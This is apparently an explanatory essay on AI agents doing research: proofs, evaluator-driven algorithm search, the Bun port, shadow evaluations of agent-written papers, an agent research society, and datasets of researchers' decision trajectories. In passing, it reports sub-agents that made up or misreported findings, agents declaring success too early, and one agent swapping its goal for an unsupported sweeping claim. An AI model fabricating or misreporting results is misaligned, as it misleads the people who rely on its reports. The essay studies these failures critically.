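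A second theorem shows slightly better how models build on people's work. It concerns games in which two players share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. If they can't be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning n rounds at once should fall exponentially as n grows. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved only that it falls at least polynomially, for instance as 1/n. OpenAI has since announced a proof of the exponential version. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his paper ended and uses additional techniques to get past the limits of his method. About a month earlier, he had tried GPT 5.5 on the problem without much progress. He presumes the proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but he will need time to digest it.

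Impagliazzo is uneasy about this division of labour. In an AFP interview that The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he said the same researchers used to do both the glamorous work of solving problems and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining solutions. He now expects AI to do much or most of the solving. He also regrets that no person can describe how they thought of the refutation, since he often finds the thinking more valuable than the solution.

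Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner and colleagues found that much of the affected work survives if it rests on an older, weaker conjecture from 1990. That conjecture is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent, though smaller than n, grows faster than n^c for every such c.

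One example is finding a round trip that visits every point of a network drawn without crossing lines. The old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm that takes far fewer than 2^(√n) steps, and the 1990 conjecture still rules out one that takes 2^(n^0.49). The conjecture mainly loses finer distinctions, such as the one between problems that need 2^n steps and problems that need 2^(n log n). Brunner and colleagues used GPT 6.1 Sol to draft text, find literature and help with the proofs, and say they take responsibility for the result.

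### Algorithms found by searching for a better score

An algorithm can be much easier to check if someone has decided beforehand how to score it. Most agents that work this way follow the design of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025). A person supplies a first program and an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and returns a score. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes a change to one of them. The evaluator runs the new version, and the system keeps it if it scores well. This can repeat thousands of times without anyone reading the code.

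AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4×4 tables of complex numbers, called matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years, according to State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*

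Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because they can be cut into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block cut again, so the saving compounds. After ten rounds, for matrices with about a million rows, the method uses (48/49)^10, or about 81%, of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs. This doesn't make a program 19% faster, because additions and moving data also take time.

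The check is exact. Each of the 16 numbers in the answer is a sum of products of one entry from each matrix, and there are 256 possible products. A checker expands the 48 multiplications and compares the resulting 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones, 64 of which are 1 and the rest 0. If they all match, the method works for every pair of matrices.

The system decides which programs to keep using only their scores, so the score must reward partial progress. If the evaluator reported only the number of multiplications in a correct method, nearly every attempt would score 49 or fail, and the search would have nothing to guide it toward 48. Measuring how close a method with 48 multiplications comes to satisfying the 4,096 conditions lets the system keep the programs that get closer.

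A search like this would probably have discarded the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An evaluator that scored programs by their speed on sample problems would most likely have ranked them below much simpler algorithms at every input size they could run. Their advantage is shown only by the proof, and nobody knows how to score an incomplete proof idea.

Newer systems, such as the agent that produced Cognizant's circle-packing record, use the same loop at low cost. Progress costs more when people have already spent years improving the score. In the contest to train a language model faster, for example, the agents METR tested made very little progress for the money spent.

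Scores that vary by chance cause another problem. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 versions of a program that are all equally fast, and timings vary randomly by about 0.5%. The best of the 1,000 would look about 1.6% faster than average, so the team has to time it again before believing the gain. A matrix formula doesn't need this repeat check because it is either right or wrong.

The State of AI Report doesn't count AlphaEvolve's result as a discovery that an agent made from start to finish, because people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided that the result mattered. Writing the evaluator is a larger contribution than it may seem, since it requires knowing exactly what would make one result better than another.

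### The port of Bun

Large programs rarely have a single score, but many have tests. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of websites, outside a browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, completed a port of Bun covering 535,496 lines in 11 days. A port rebuilds a program in another language or for another system while keeping its behaviour. Sumner used about 50 agent workflows and was the only engineer supervising them.

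That is about 49,000 lines a day, far more than Sumner could have read. Reading the code once at five seconds a line would take about 744 hours, and there are only 264 hours in 11 days. He must therefore have supervised mostly by setting up the work, looking at samples and failures, and deciding what the agents should do next.

The human labour can be estimated only roughly, though more easily than for a theorem. A programmer who could port and debug 1,000 lines a day would need a little over two working years, and one who managed 300 would need about seven. So the agents, with one person in charge, probably did several years of one person's work in less than two weeks.

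The port suited agents unusually well because the old version of Bun already defined what the new one had to do. Bun's existing tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs that run on Bun and compare the actual results with the expected ones. They test only Bun's external behaviour, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. An agent can run them after each change, and if they don't cover some case, it can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the results. Mishra-Sharma's agent could similarly compare its cosmology solver with CLASS, the reference program.

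A program can pass every test and still leak a little memory with each request until it crashes after a week, or fail only when two operations happen in a particular order. These faults tend to appear when many people use a program for a long time. A port is more likely to have them than a small change, because it replaces code that years of use had tested in ways nobody wrote down. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner isn't a neutral judge of how well the agents did.

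### Labour, supervision and confidence

| Result | Human labour replaced | What people did | Grounds for confidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Unknown; few people were trying to refute it | None for the core algorithm, Anthropic says; experts review the proofs | Lean proofs from two companies | Whether the formal statements are right |
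| Matrix multiplication with 48 products | Unknown; the record had stood for 56 years | Chose the problem and wrote the evaluator | An exact check of 4,096 coefficients | Almost none |
| Port of Bun | Roughly two to seven years for one programmer | One engineer supervised for 11 days | Existing tests and the old version | Faults that the tests don't cover |

Only the Bun port clearly replaced years of labour, and the agents had a working program that completely described the goal. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem had the same advantage, since Wiles had already written the proof. Agents refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis without such a guide, but nobody knows how much work that took.

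The results also differ in how much damage a mistake does. If the tests missed one fault per 10,000 lines of Bun, the port would contain about 54 faults. Most users might never notice any of them, and programmers could fix them one at a time as people reported them. But a single mistake can invalidate a whole proof, and OpenAI lost three manuscripts because of one wrong sign.

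## Choosing questions and knowing when work is finished

Sumner had already decided to port Bun, so the agents that did the work never had to judge whether it was worth doing, and they could run the tests to see how much was left. Most research starts without a fixed goal or a test that shows when the work is finished. Someone has to choose the question, decide what evidence would settle it, abandon approaches that aren't working, and recognise when the answer is good enough. These are research decisions, meaning choices that change a project's method, experiments or direction, and no automatic checker scores them.

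### Why these decisions matter more in long projects

The person who sets an afternoon's task has usually made most of these decisions already, and a bad one wastes an afternoon. In the decay calculation, the physicists choose their question before they write the first integral. If experiments turn out to be far too imprecise for the new term to matter, they will have spent all 1,600 hours on a number nobody needs, even though every stage passes every check. A longer project also involves more such choices, and more of the later work depends on the early ones.

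Giving up on a method is hard because a slow method and a hopeless one look the same while they are failing. Say the physicists start with a 50% chance that their method can handle the difficult integrals, and that if it can, they have a 25% chance of succeeding in any given month. After m months without success, the chance that the method can work at all is

0.75^m / (0.75^m + 1)

The physicists' confidence in the method should fall to 30% after three months of failure and 15% after six. The chance of success in the following month falls from 12.5% at the start to about 7%, then about 4%. Whether to continue after three months depends on what else they could do with the time and on how confident they were at the start. If they had started with 90% confidence, they should still give the method a 62% chance of working after six months of failure. A checker would return "not solved" every month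 in both cases. An experienced physicist makes this decision better mainly because her initial estimate is better.

Deciding when to stop also requires judging how useful further work would be. Another correct digit in the decay rate might matter a great deal to experimenters or not at all, so the physicists have to know who will use the number.

### Two unpublished papers

Testing whether agents can make such decisions requires a question that an expert already knows well but no agent can look up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. The team gave each question to an agent and asked the paper's original authors to review the result like any other submission. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

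One question was about "personas", the characters a language model can take on, and how people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector should warn the user when new data differ from the data the model started with, since the model's predictions may then be unreliable.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. It had five days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPU experiments, and full web access. It could send drafts to a reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed a bug in the harness, gave the agents a sixth day, and asked for clearer writing, but they offered no scientific advice.

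| Criterion | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both reviewers objected to poorly motivated data and experiments, conclusions the evidence didn't support, and writing that obscured the agent's findings. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre". Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

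The agents had no trouble with the practical work. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing environments and wrote literature reviews that impressed both reviewers. Their first hypotheses resembled those the original authors had started with. The personas agent also made a small discovery that interested its reviewer. Other researchers had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

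The agents went wrong mostly in how they responded to early setbacks. The detector agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that the signals it was looking for don't exist. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

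Some invented numbers show how large the leap was. Let each approach have a one-in-three chance of working, and let a small experiment detect a working approach 30% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the approach works is still

(⅓ × 0.7) / (⅓ × 0.7 + ⅔ × 0.95) ≈ 27%

If the six approaches are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one works despite the six negative results. That chance would be only about 26% if the experiments had been large enough to detect a working approach 90% of the time. The agent had the resources to run larger experiments, so its mistake was misjudging what evidence would settle the question.

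The personas agent set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to compare three methods. It got encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. A fairer comparison with a rival method later overturned the agent's main claim.

In about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen raised later. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The most damaging objections came in long lists with minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. Either agent could have started again with a fresh sub-agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but neither did, and each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

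Trehan and Chopra's agents had almost the opposite problem, declaring success too early. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents faked or hid results, and the main agent caught all five cases in which sub-agents made up or misreported findings. An agent can evidently be honest and careful about each result and still give up on the wrong things.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be good enough to help train better researchers, since they reliably rejected bad drafts. But the team had only bad drafts to show them, as it points out, so a program that rejected everything would have had the same record.

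### A second model and the limits of two cases

The team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, Codex, in case OpenClaw had limited Opus 4.8. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money switching between hypotheses and began to scale up a promising one only when little was left. It found a real dataset whose contents had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. The team still judged that its paper made no original contribution and that its experiments used too little data.

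Two failures can't establish a success rate. Agents that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The low scores are more informative than the number of failures, because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance. Before seeing any results, twelve of the team's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would get at least a "weak accept", so failure wasn't a foregone conclusion. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on them.

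The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, which may have made them stricter. They also co-authored the evaluation. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and it has released the reviews so that others can judge them. The most useful check on the scores would be to have independent reviewers read the same papers without knowing who wrote them.

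The set-up may also have caused some of the failures. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative claim. The bug in OpenClaw also forced both agents to start new sessions and lose their accumulated context, 14 times for the detector agent and five times for the personas agent. The detector paper scored lower, though the team saw no difference in how the two runs failed.

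The original authors had months and far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, because the agents didn't use what they had. Their argument is persuasive for these two models, but it may not apply to a model that can plan a week properly, which might benefit a lot from a second week.

### Twelve weeks on alphaXiv

Agents that work alone have nobody to tell them that a topic is dull. An experiment on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints, gave agents hundreds of colleagues, all of them also agents. According to iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, it ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026, and 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. *A Society of AI Scientists*, the report on the experiment by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors (Torres, 2026, *No.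 036*), came out on 19 November and has not yet gone through peer review.

People at each laboratory chose the models, research topics and budgets. According to Maier (2026) in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Within those topics, the agents formed their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments. According to Baomoi's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, it is uncertain how strictly people kept to these limits because the laboratories reported their own involvement.

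Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so agents could check one another's results by running the code. Each study came with its code and data, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the files they came from. The agents discussed plans and results in 229 chat rooms they set up themselves. One laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the papers and reran experiments.

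Agents were quite willing to take back their claims. Maier reports that in the first laboratory to join, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours. Failed experiments counted as much as successful ones, which removes one of the usual reasons people defend weak results.

Baomoi reports that when important criticisms were tested against the code and data, the main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 cases. The wording doesn't make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. Either agents were publishing many false findings that only a rerun could expose, or about half of the reviewers' serious objections were mistaken. Both are reasons to run the code rather than rely on agents that only read one another's work. These cases had attracted serious criticism, so they don't give an error rate for all 936 studies.

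To compare the studies with human work, the organisers had two AI judges score 202 of them alongside recent preprints by people, without telling the judges which were which. iXBT gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Conclusions match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

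Using the same judges for both groups corrects for judges that are generous to everyone, but not for judges that prefer one kind of paper. A language model may well recognise the orderly, heavily qualified prose of another language model, and it may count every extra robustness check as rigour. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also ran many robustness checks, and human experts gave them 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality. If the judges favoured agents in this way, the scores overstate the agents' lead in rigour and understate the human lead in novelty.

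AI judges also disagree with one another. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, describes a preprint which found that review recommendations varied by a factor of six between models that read the same papers. Two judges are too few to average out differences of that size. The novelty gap is only 0.4 points, so it might disappear or double with another pair of judges. Researchers who know the field could settle this by reading a sample of perhaps 30 agent papers and 30 human ones.

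Other evidence agrees with the novelty scores. The organisers saw that agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and Baomoi adds that the agents preferred to cite work from their own group. Although the agents had colleagues, reviewers and a journal, people still had to go through the studies afterwards to decide which results were important.

The community as a whole ran for twelve weeks, but none of these accounts describes a single line of work that lasted throughout. Most laboratories can't have taken part for the full period, because the experiment began with one, grew to five and only then reached 35. There were as many studies as agents, so the average agent wrote one. The experiment is therefore evidence about hundreds of short projects with some shared memory, which are much less demanding than keeping one project on a sensible course for three months.

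### The next step before a detour

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment one step at a time. *When AI builds itself* describes how the company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, the company looked for a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting the work back on track.

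The company found 129 of these moments. It showed Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked each for its next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

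Anthropic says this doesn't compare human and machine judgment on equal terms, because it picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. This selection has a large effect. If a model were exactly as good as the researcher, and the quality of each one's choices varied at random from moment to moment, the model would win 75% of the time in the half of cases where the researcher did worse than usual, and only 25% of the time in the other half.

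An overall comparison would also need moments when the researcher chose well, where the model should win less often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it won 20% of those. If a fraction q of all decisions resemble the 129 moments and the rest are ones where the researcher chose well, the model's overall share of wins is

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If the two kinds were equally common, the model would win 42% of the time overall. To win half the time, it would have to face the first kind in at least 68% of decisions. Nobody has reported how common each kind is in ordinary research, and many decisions may fit neither. The 64% win rate on the 129 moments therefore doesn't show whether the model chooses better or worse than Anthropic's researchers on average. Its suggestions could still be useful at moments like these, but a researcher doesn't know in advance which moments those are and would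 need some way to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more informative than either number alone because both models were tested on the same moments. The 64% alone is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, so the improvement is probably real, but the estimate of its size is very rough.

The judge was also Claude, so it may have favored suggestions that resembled its own. It had information about where the researcher's choice led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might also have led to a detour. And because the researchers were working with Claude at the time, some of the "human" choices may have started as suggestions from an earlier model. Carrying out both choices at a sample of these moments would show which saved time, but would require doing some of the research twice.

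### Is judgment a separate ability?

Researchers who think judgment is a separate ability that today's models lack can point to the agents' uneven performance in the shadow evaluations. The agents did nearly all of the engineering but almost none of the rethinking, and a different company's model failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues connect this with a known weakness of language models, which seldom question the premise of a request. They also cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which three leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve. An agent that doesn't learn from repeated attempts would probably also be poor at deciding when to abandon a method.

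In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents did well at research once people had made the hard choices, which were choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. The agents designed every experiment themselves to study whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The group of agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The method then failed to carry over cleanly to full-size models, which the score didn't measure and the agents had no reason to check.

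The opposing view is that judgment improves as other abilities do, only later. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be something models fail at for a time and then learn, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. It also reports that by May 2026 Claude completed 76% of the most open-ended tasks from the company's engineers without needing correction, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judges what counts as a success. The shadow evaluations also offer some support, since the agents wrote worse papers and only skimmed the literature in trial runs with Opus 4.8's extended reasoning switched off.

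Newer models have also done better on whole projects. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a test of nine agents on open research problems from 15 papers. None of the 135 submissions met every requirement, but that standard hides much of the difference between agents, because small failure rates add up over many requirements as they do over many stages. Under a more lenient standard, GPT-6 Astra completed eight of the 15 projects and Claude Opus 5.5 completed four. The other agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol (the model in Kirgis and colleagues' second run), each completed at most one. A jump from at most one project to eight between two models from the same company is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier. Some of the improvement may come from greater care, though. Astra fully met the requirements for research integrity, such as reporting comparison results correctly, on 11 projects, compared with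 six for Sol.

Part of this disagreement arises because the two sides measure different decisions. Anthropic's test measures how well models choose the next step in a session, and they are improving at that. Kirgis and colleagues looked at whether an agent would throw away two days of work and start again, which nobody has yet tracked across several generations of models. A model could become excellent at choosing next steps and still follow a hopeless plan to its end. If judgment improves with general capability, models like Astra should restart failing projects more often than Opus 4.8 did. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, which would test this directly.

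Anthropic argues that progress will speed up even if Claude never acquires good taste, because setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. At 5%, the decay calculation would need 80 hours of a physicist's time instead of 1,600. But the physicists in the example chose their numerical technique after working on the integrals for eight months and learning what the old method couldn't do. Someone who spends only 80 hours on the project, most of them reading summaries, may not know enough to make that choice.

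## How researchers' work is recorded and turned into data

Published papers leave out failed attempts, such as the physicists' first method, and rejected options, such as the approximation they turned down. Authors also arrange a paper so that readers can follow the argument, which obscures the order of events. The Nobel laureate Peter Medawar argued in 1963 that the scientific paper was a fraud because its form misrepresents the thinking behind it. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an investor's essay, cites his argument and describes one attempted remedy, a journal for negative results in biomedicine. The journal published only about 200 papers in fifteen years before it closed in 2017, and even those reported conclusions rather than the options researchers had weighed.

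### Where a fuller record can come from

Pinkard and Norlin point out in *The missing data for intelligent scientific instruments* that most laboratory instruments save only the results and discard the operator's commands. Programmers save more of their work. Git stores a project as a series of commits, each a dated set of changes to its files, usually with a short message. Many researchers publish these histories on GitHub, a website for sharing code. But someone may work for a week between commits, and the history won't include anything they tried and deleted during that week.

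Keystroke records fill in such gaps. *ScholaWrite*, a project by Minnesota NLP at the University of Minnesota, records which keys researchers press, and when, as they write papers in the online editor Overleaf. For programming, *crowd-code-dataset-1.0*, from the AI research group p(doom), contains character-level edits, movements between files and terminal use from 25 people over six months. The group then recorded its own screens for *AGI-CAST-0.6k*, which has 646 hours of video. The four members recorded about 160 hours each, a tenth of the labour in the decay calculation. Video can also show what people were looking at, such as a graph that made them change course.

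Researchers' conversations need to be recorded separately. Alasdair Russell, who leads a genome-editing group at Cambridge, thinks "the gold" is in discussions of how to do an experiment and what its data mean. Air Street Press reports that his group logs its spoken and written exchanges and arranges the ideas in a graph. The graph branches when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, and a branch becomes inactive when someone quietly stops pursuing it.

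People working with an AI agent have to type much of what they would otherwise have said aloud. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 popular GitHub repositories, with the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call and its result. *SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 sessions from developers who opted into logging, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found another 14,789 in chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories. According to *AgentLogs*, the SWE-chat sample is biased towards successful sessions because developers contribute by installing a logging tool and committing its output.

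An agent's description of its work also differs from a record of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) therefore divides SWE-chat sessions into the plan, the steps the agent carried out, and the agent's narration, and looks for what the narration omits. Only about a fifth of its 5,851 sessions contain a machine-readable plan.

Most of these sessions are ordinary programming. *Scientist World* (2026) instead records about 6,400 hours of agents doing research. An average attempt runs for 5.4 hours and includes 25 experiments and six revisions of the method. These records include every failure, but they come from agents rather than human researchers, so a model that imitated them could learn the habits of the detector agent that dismissed six approaches in 14 hours.

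Companies also pay experts to write solutions or correct a model's. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes how a friend, a mathematics student, did this on a platform called Outlier. He gave a model a problem with one definite answer. If its reasoning went wrong, he marked the first wrong line and wrote the correct step, and the model continued from there. It typically needed up to four corrections. These corrections record where an argument fails and what an expert would have written instead. But since the problem must have a known answer, the expert never has to decide whether a question is worth pursuing or whether to give up on a method.

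### From 15,000 papers to 599 histories

Code histories are the easiest of these sources to collect after the fact. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used them to build ResearchTrails, a dataset of research decisions described in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*. They started with the papers from four years of the NeurIPS conference and kept those with a usable code history.

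| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Indexed papers, 2022–2025 | 15,234 |
| Linked to a code repository that names the paper | 5,037 |
| Usable history from before publication | 677 |
| At least five confirmed decisions | 599 |

The third stage removed the largest share of the repositories it received. To pass, a repository needed at least five commits made before the paper went online. The first had to be at least 30 days before that date, and at least two had to have research-related words in their messages. Most of the rejected repositories had too few commits or too short a history, probably because many groups upload their code only when the paper is nearly finished.

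About 4% of the papers therefore produced a trajectory. These 599 research projects aren't typical, because all of them ended in a paper at a leading conference. The dataset contains many decisions to drop a method but none to drop a whole project, even though that decision saves the most time when a project is hopeless.

### How commits become decisions

A single commit is usually too small to count as a research decision. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, someone changes the code for a router, the part of a model that directs inputs to different sub-networks, then updates the training script and plots the results. Together, these commits make up one decision, to study the new router as an alternative to the old one. A commit can also contain several decisions.

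GPT-5.6 Sol sorts a project's commits by reading them in order, in batches, along with the decisions it has found so far. It judges whether each commit is irrelevant, supports or revises an earlier decision, begins a new one, or contains several decisions. It keeps unclear commits in a separate list until later ones explain them. It uses the paper's title and abstract only to tell whether a change concerns the paper. It isn't given the full paper, because it might then reconstruct a tidy path to the published result instead of the one the researchers took.

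It classed 57% of the commits as irrelevant, such as typo corrections and library updates. It has to quote the code that supports each decision. A program then compares each quotation with the stored changes, discards any that don't match character for character, and rejects decisions left without evidence. The remaining decisions have an average of 7.5 pieces of evidence each.

This prevents invented evidence, but the model can still misinterpret a real quotation. A line that sets a parameter to 0.1 might be a deliberate experiment or left over from a test. Asking researchers to label a sample of their own commits would show how often the model misreads them.

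The process is cheap compared with recording people. GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1.2 billion tokens while sorting the commits, or roughly 92,000 per decision.

### What the 13,271 decisions contain

Of the decisions, 51% change an experiment, 39% change the method, and the remaining 9% are ablations, which vary or remove part of a method to find out how much that part matters. The median project has 15 decisions, and the longest has 205.

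In one project, researchers tried to adjust a trained network without retraining it, by replacing ReLU, a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero. They introduced a smooth replacement on 6 September 2024. Four days later they rewrote it so that one setting would turn it back into ReLU, and on 25 November they replaced that version with a mixture of two functions. Between these changes, they spent some time training on noisy images, without success.

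In another project, on speeding up models by merging similar pieces of their input, the researchers made a change that had no effect on which pieces the text model chose. They had ranked the pieces by the mean of N similarity scores, and on 5 March 2024 they switched to the sum plus the mean. The sum is N times the mean, so every score was multiplied by N + 1 and the ranking stayed the same. No paper would report this step, but a model trained to imitate the researchers would learn from it as well as from the good steps.

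Of the decisions, 76% were retained to the end, 12% were superseded by a later choice and 12% were abandoned without a replacement. The share retained is probably too high, because Gong and colleagues told the model to label a decision "retained" unless the code showed otherwise. An experiment that nobody cared about any more would still count as retained if its code was never deleted. They also told the model to choose "abandoned" whenever it wasn't sure that a later decision truly replaced the earlier one.

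The number of decisions per project fell from about 26 for 2024 papers to 14 for 2025 papers, although the later projects had more commits. Researchers may have changed how they save their work, since it seems unlikely that they made half as many choices. If so, the count partly measures their Git habits.

The history also includes only decisions that leave a trace in the code. If the two physicists compare three techniques at a blackboard and program one, the other two never appear. Neither does an idea that someone rejects after ten minutes with a pencil, which is probably how experts reject most bad ideas. The history is therefore least complete for the decisions that rely most on expert judgment.

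Most of the results that the researchers were reacting to are also missing. Gong and colleagues keep the code in computational notebooks but not its output, and they store only basic facts about logs and trained models, such as their size. A model can learn that the researchers replaced their function after four days, but not what they saw that prompted the change. The team still used these trajectories to help models predict a project's next decision.

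### Recording a project while it happens

Capturing the missing parts requires recording people as they work. Minnesota NLP's *How does real science actually get done?* invites research teams to join ResearchWorkflow, a study that follows projects for 6 to 12 months, from the start to publication where possible. The study collects keystrokes, screen video, meeting notes and documents, mostly in the background. Researchers also give three one-hour interviews about their reasoning and decisions.

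Le's *ScholaWrite2.0* describes an earlier pilot in which three researchers each recorded two sessions of one to two hours. The labels have three levels: what a person is doing (the action), why (the strategy), and how it fits into the project (the goal). For the decay calculation, the action might be running the program on one integral, the strategy finding the simplest case that fails, and the goal deciding whether the method can be saved. Keystrokes show the action, but someone has to infer the strategy and goal or ask about them. With only three interviews in up to a year, a researcher may explain a choice months after learning how it turned out.

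The study was still recruiting when it published this description, so it can't yet show whether such records are useful. It is also a large step up from the pilot, whose six sessions total 12 hours at most. One person working full-time for a year would produce about 2,000 hours.

In *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* (2025), Reinhardt proposed a far larger effort, in which the US government would fund new laboratories to do serious research while recording everything from bodycam video to keystrokes, and then train models on the recordings. Twenty organisations would get $10 million each over two years. Reviewers would then choose five to continue for six more years at about $60 million a year each, for a total of $2 billion. The laboratories would close after eight years by default.

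Reinhardt gives two reasons for keeping research, recording and training in one organization. Recordings of unimportant work won't produce models that can do important work, and nobody knows in advance which data will matter, so the people training models need to be able to change what the laboratory records. Both reasons are sensible, and the second supports starting with cheap pilots. But his case depends on the skill involved in handling equipment. In his example, a published recipe for growing carbon nanotubes doesn't mention that the reactor needs three hours to reach an even temperature. A theorist's work has fewer unwritten details of this kind, and recording it mostly requires a computer and a way to capture handwriting and conversation. The $2 billion is therefore a poor guide to the cost of recording theoretical physics.

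### Consent, pay and confidentiality

Minnesota NLP pays each team in the long study $150 every four months, up to $600, and participating researchers can also become co-authors. The recording runs in the background, so the money isn't a wage, but it is unlikely to persuade a group that fears losing an unpublished idea.

Work on Outlier paid better but less reliably. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, according to circe, but about half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If the model solved a problem quickly, the platform considered it too easy and paid nothing. It eventually closed the student's account without saying exactly what he had done wrong. This is one person's experience, but a platform that pays only for problems that are hard for the model will collect an unusual sample of mathematics.

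Screen video records people who never agreed to take part, such as a colleague who emails an unpublished result. Reinhardt would remove faces and voices and give only vetted users access to the raw data. Minnesota NLP stores keystrokes anonymously, but the text of a draft identifies its authors once the paper appears. Stricter protection can remove what makes the record useful. *AgentLogs* reports that TraceLab, another collection, removes prompts, tool inputs and the agent's output before release, which leaves little evidence of how a decision was made.

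Gong and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using public repositories and excluding those whose licences restrict research use. Still, people who published their code in 2022 probably didn't expect anyone to reconstruct their false starts from it.

### Trajectories written backwards

Language models can generate records of research work without anyone having to observe researchers. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) starts with finished papers and proposals and has language models write a plausible path to each. The dataset contains 1,170 of these trajectories, with a median of 100 tool calls per trajectory. The trajectories cover searching the literature, checking claims and comparing ideas. Of these, 688 end in a full research proposal and 482 stop at an idea.

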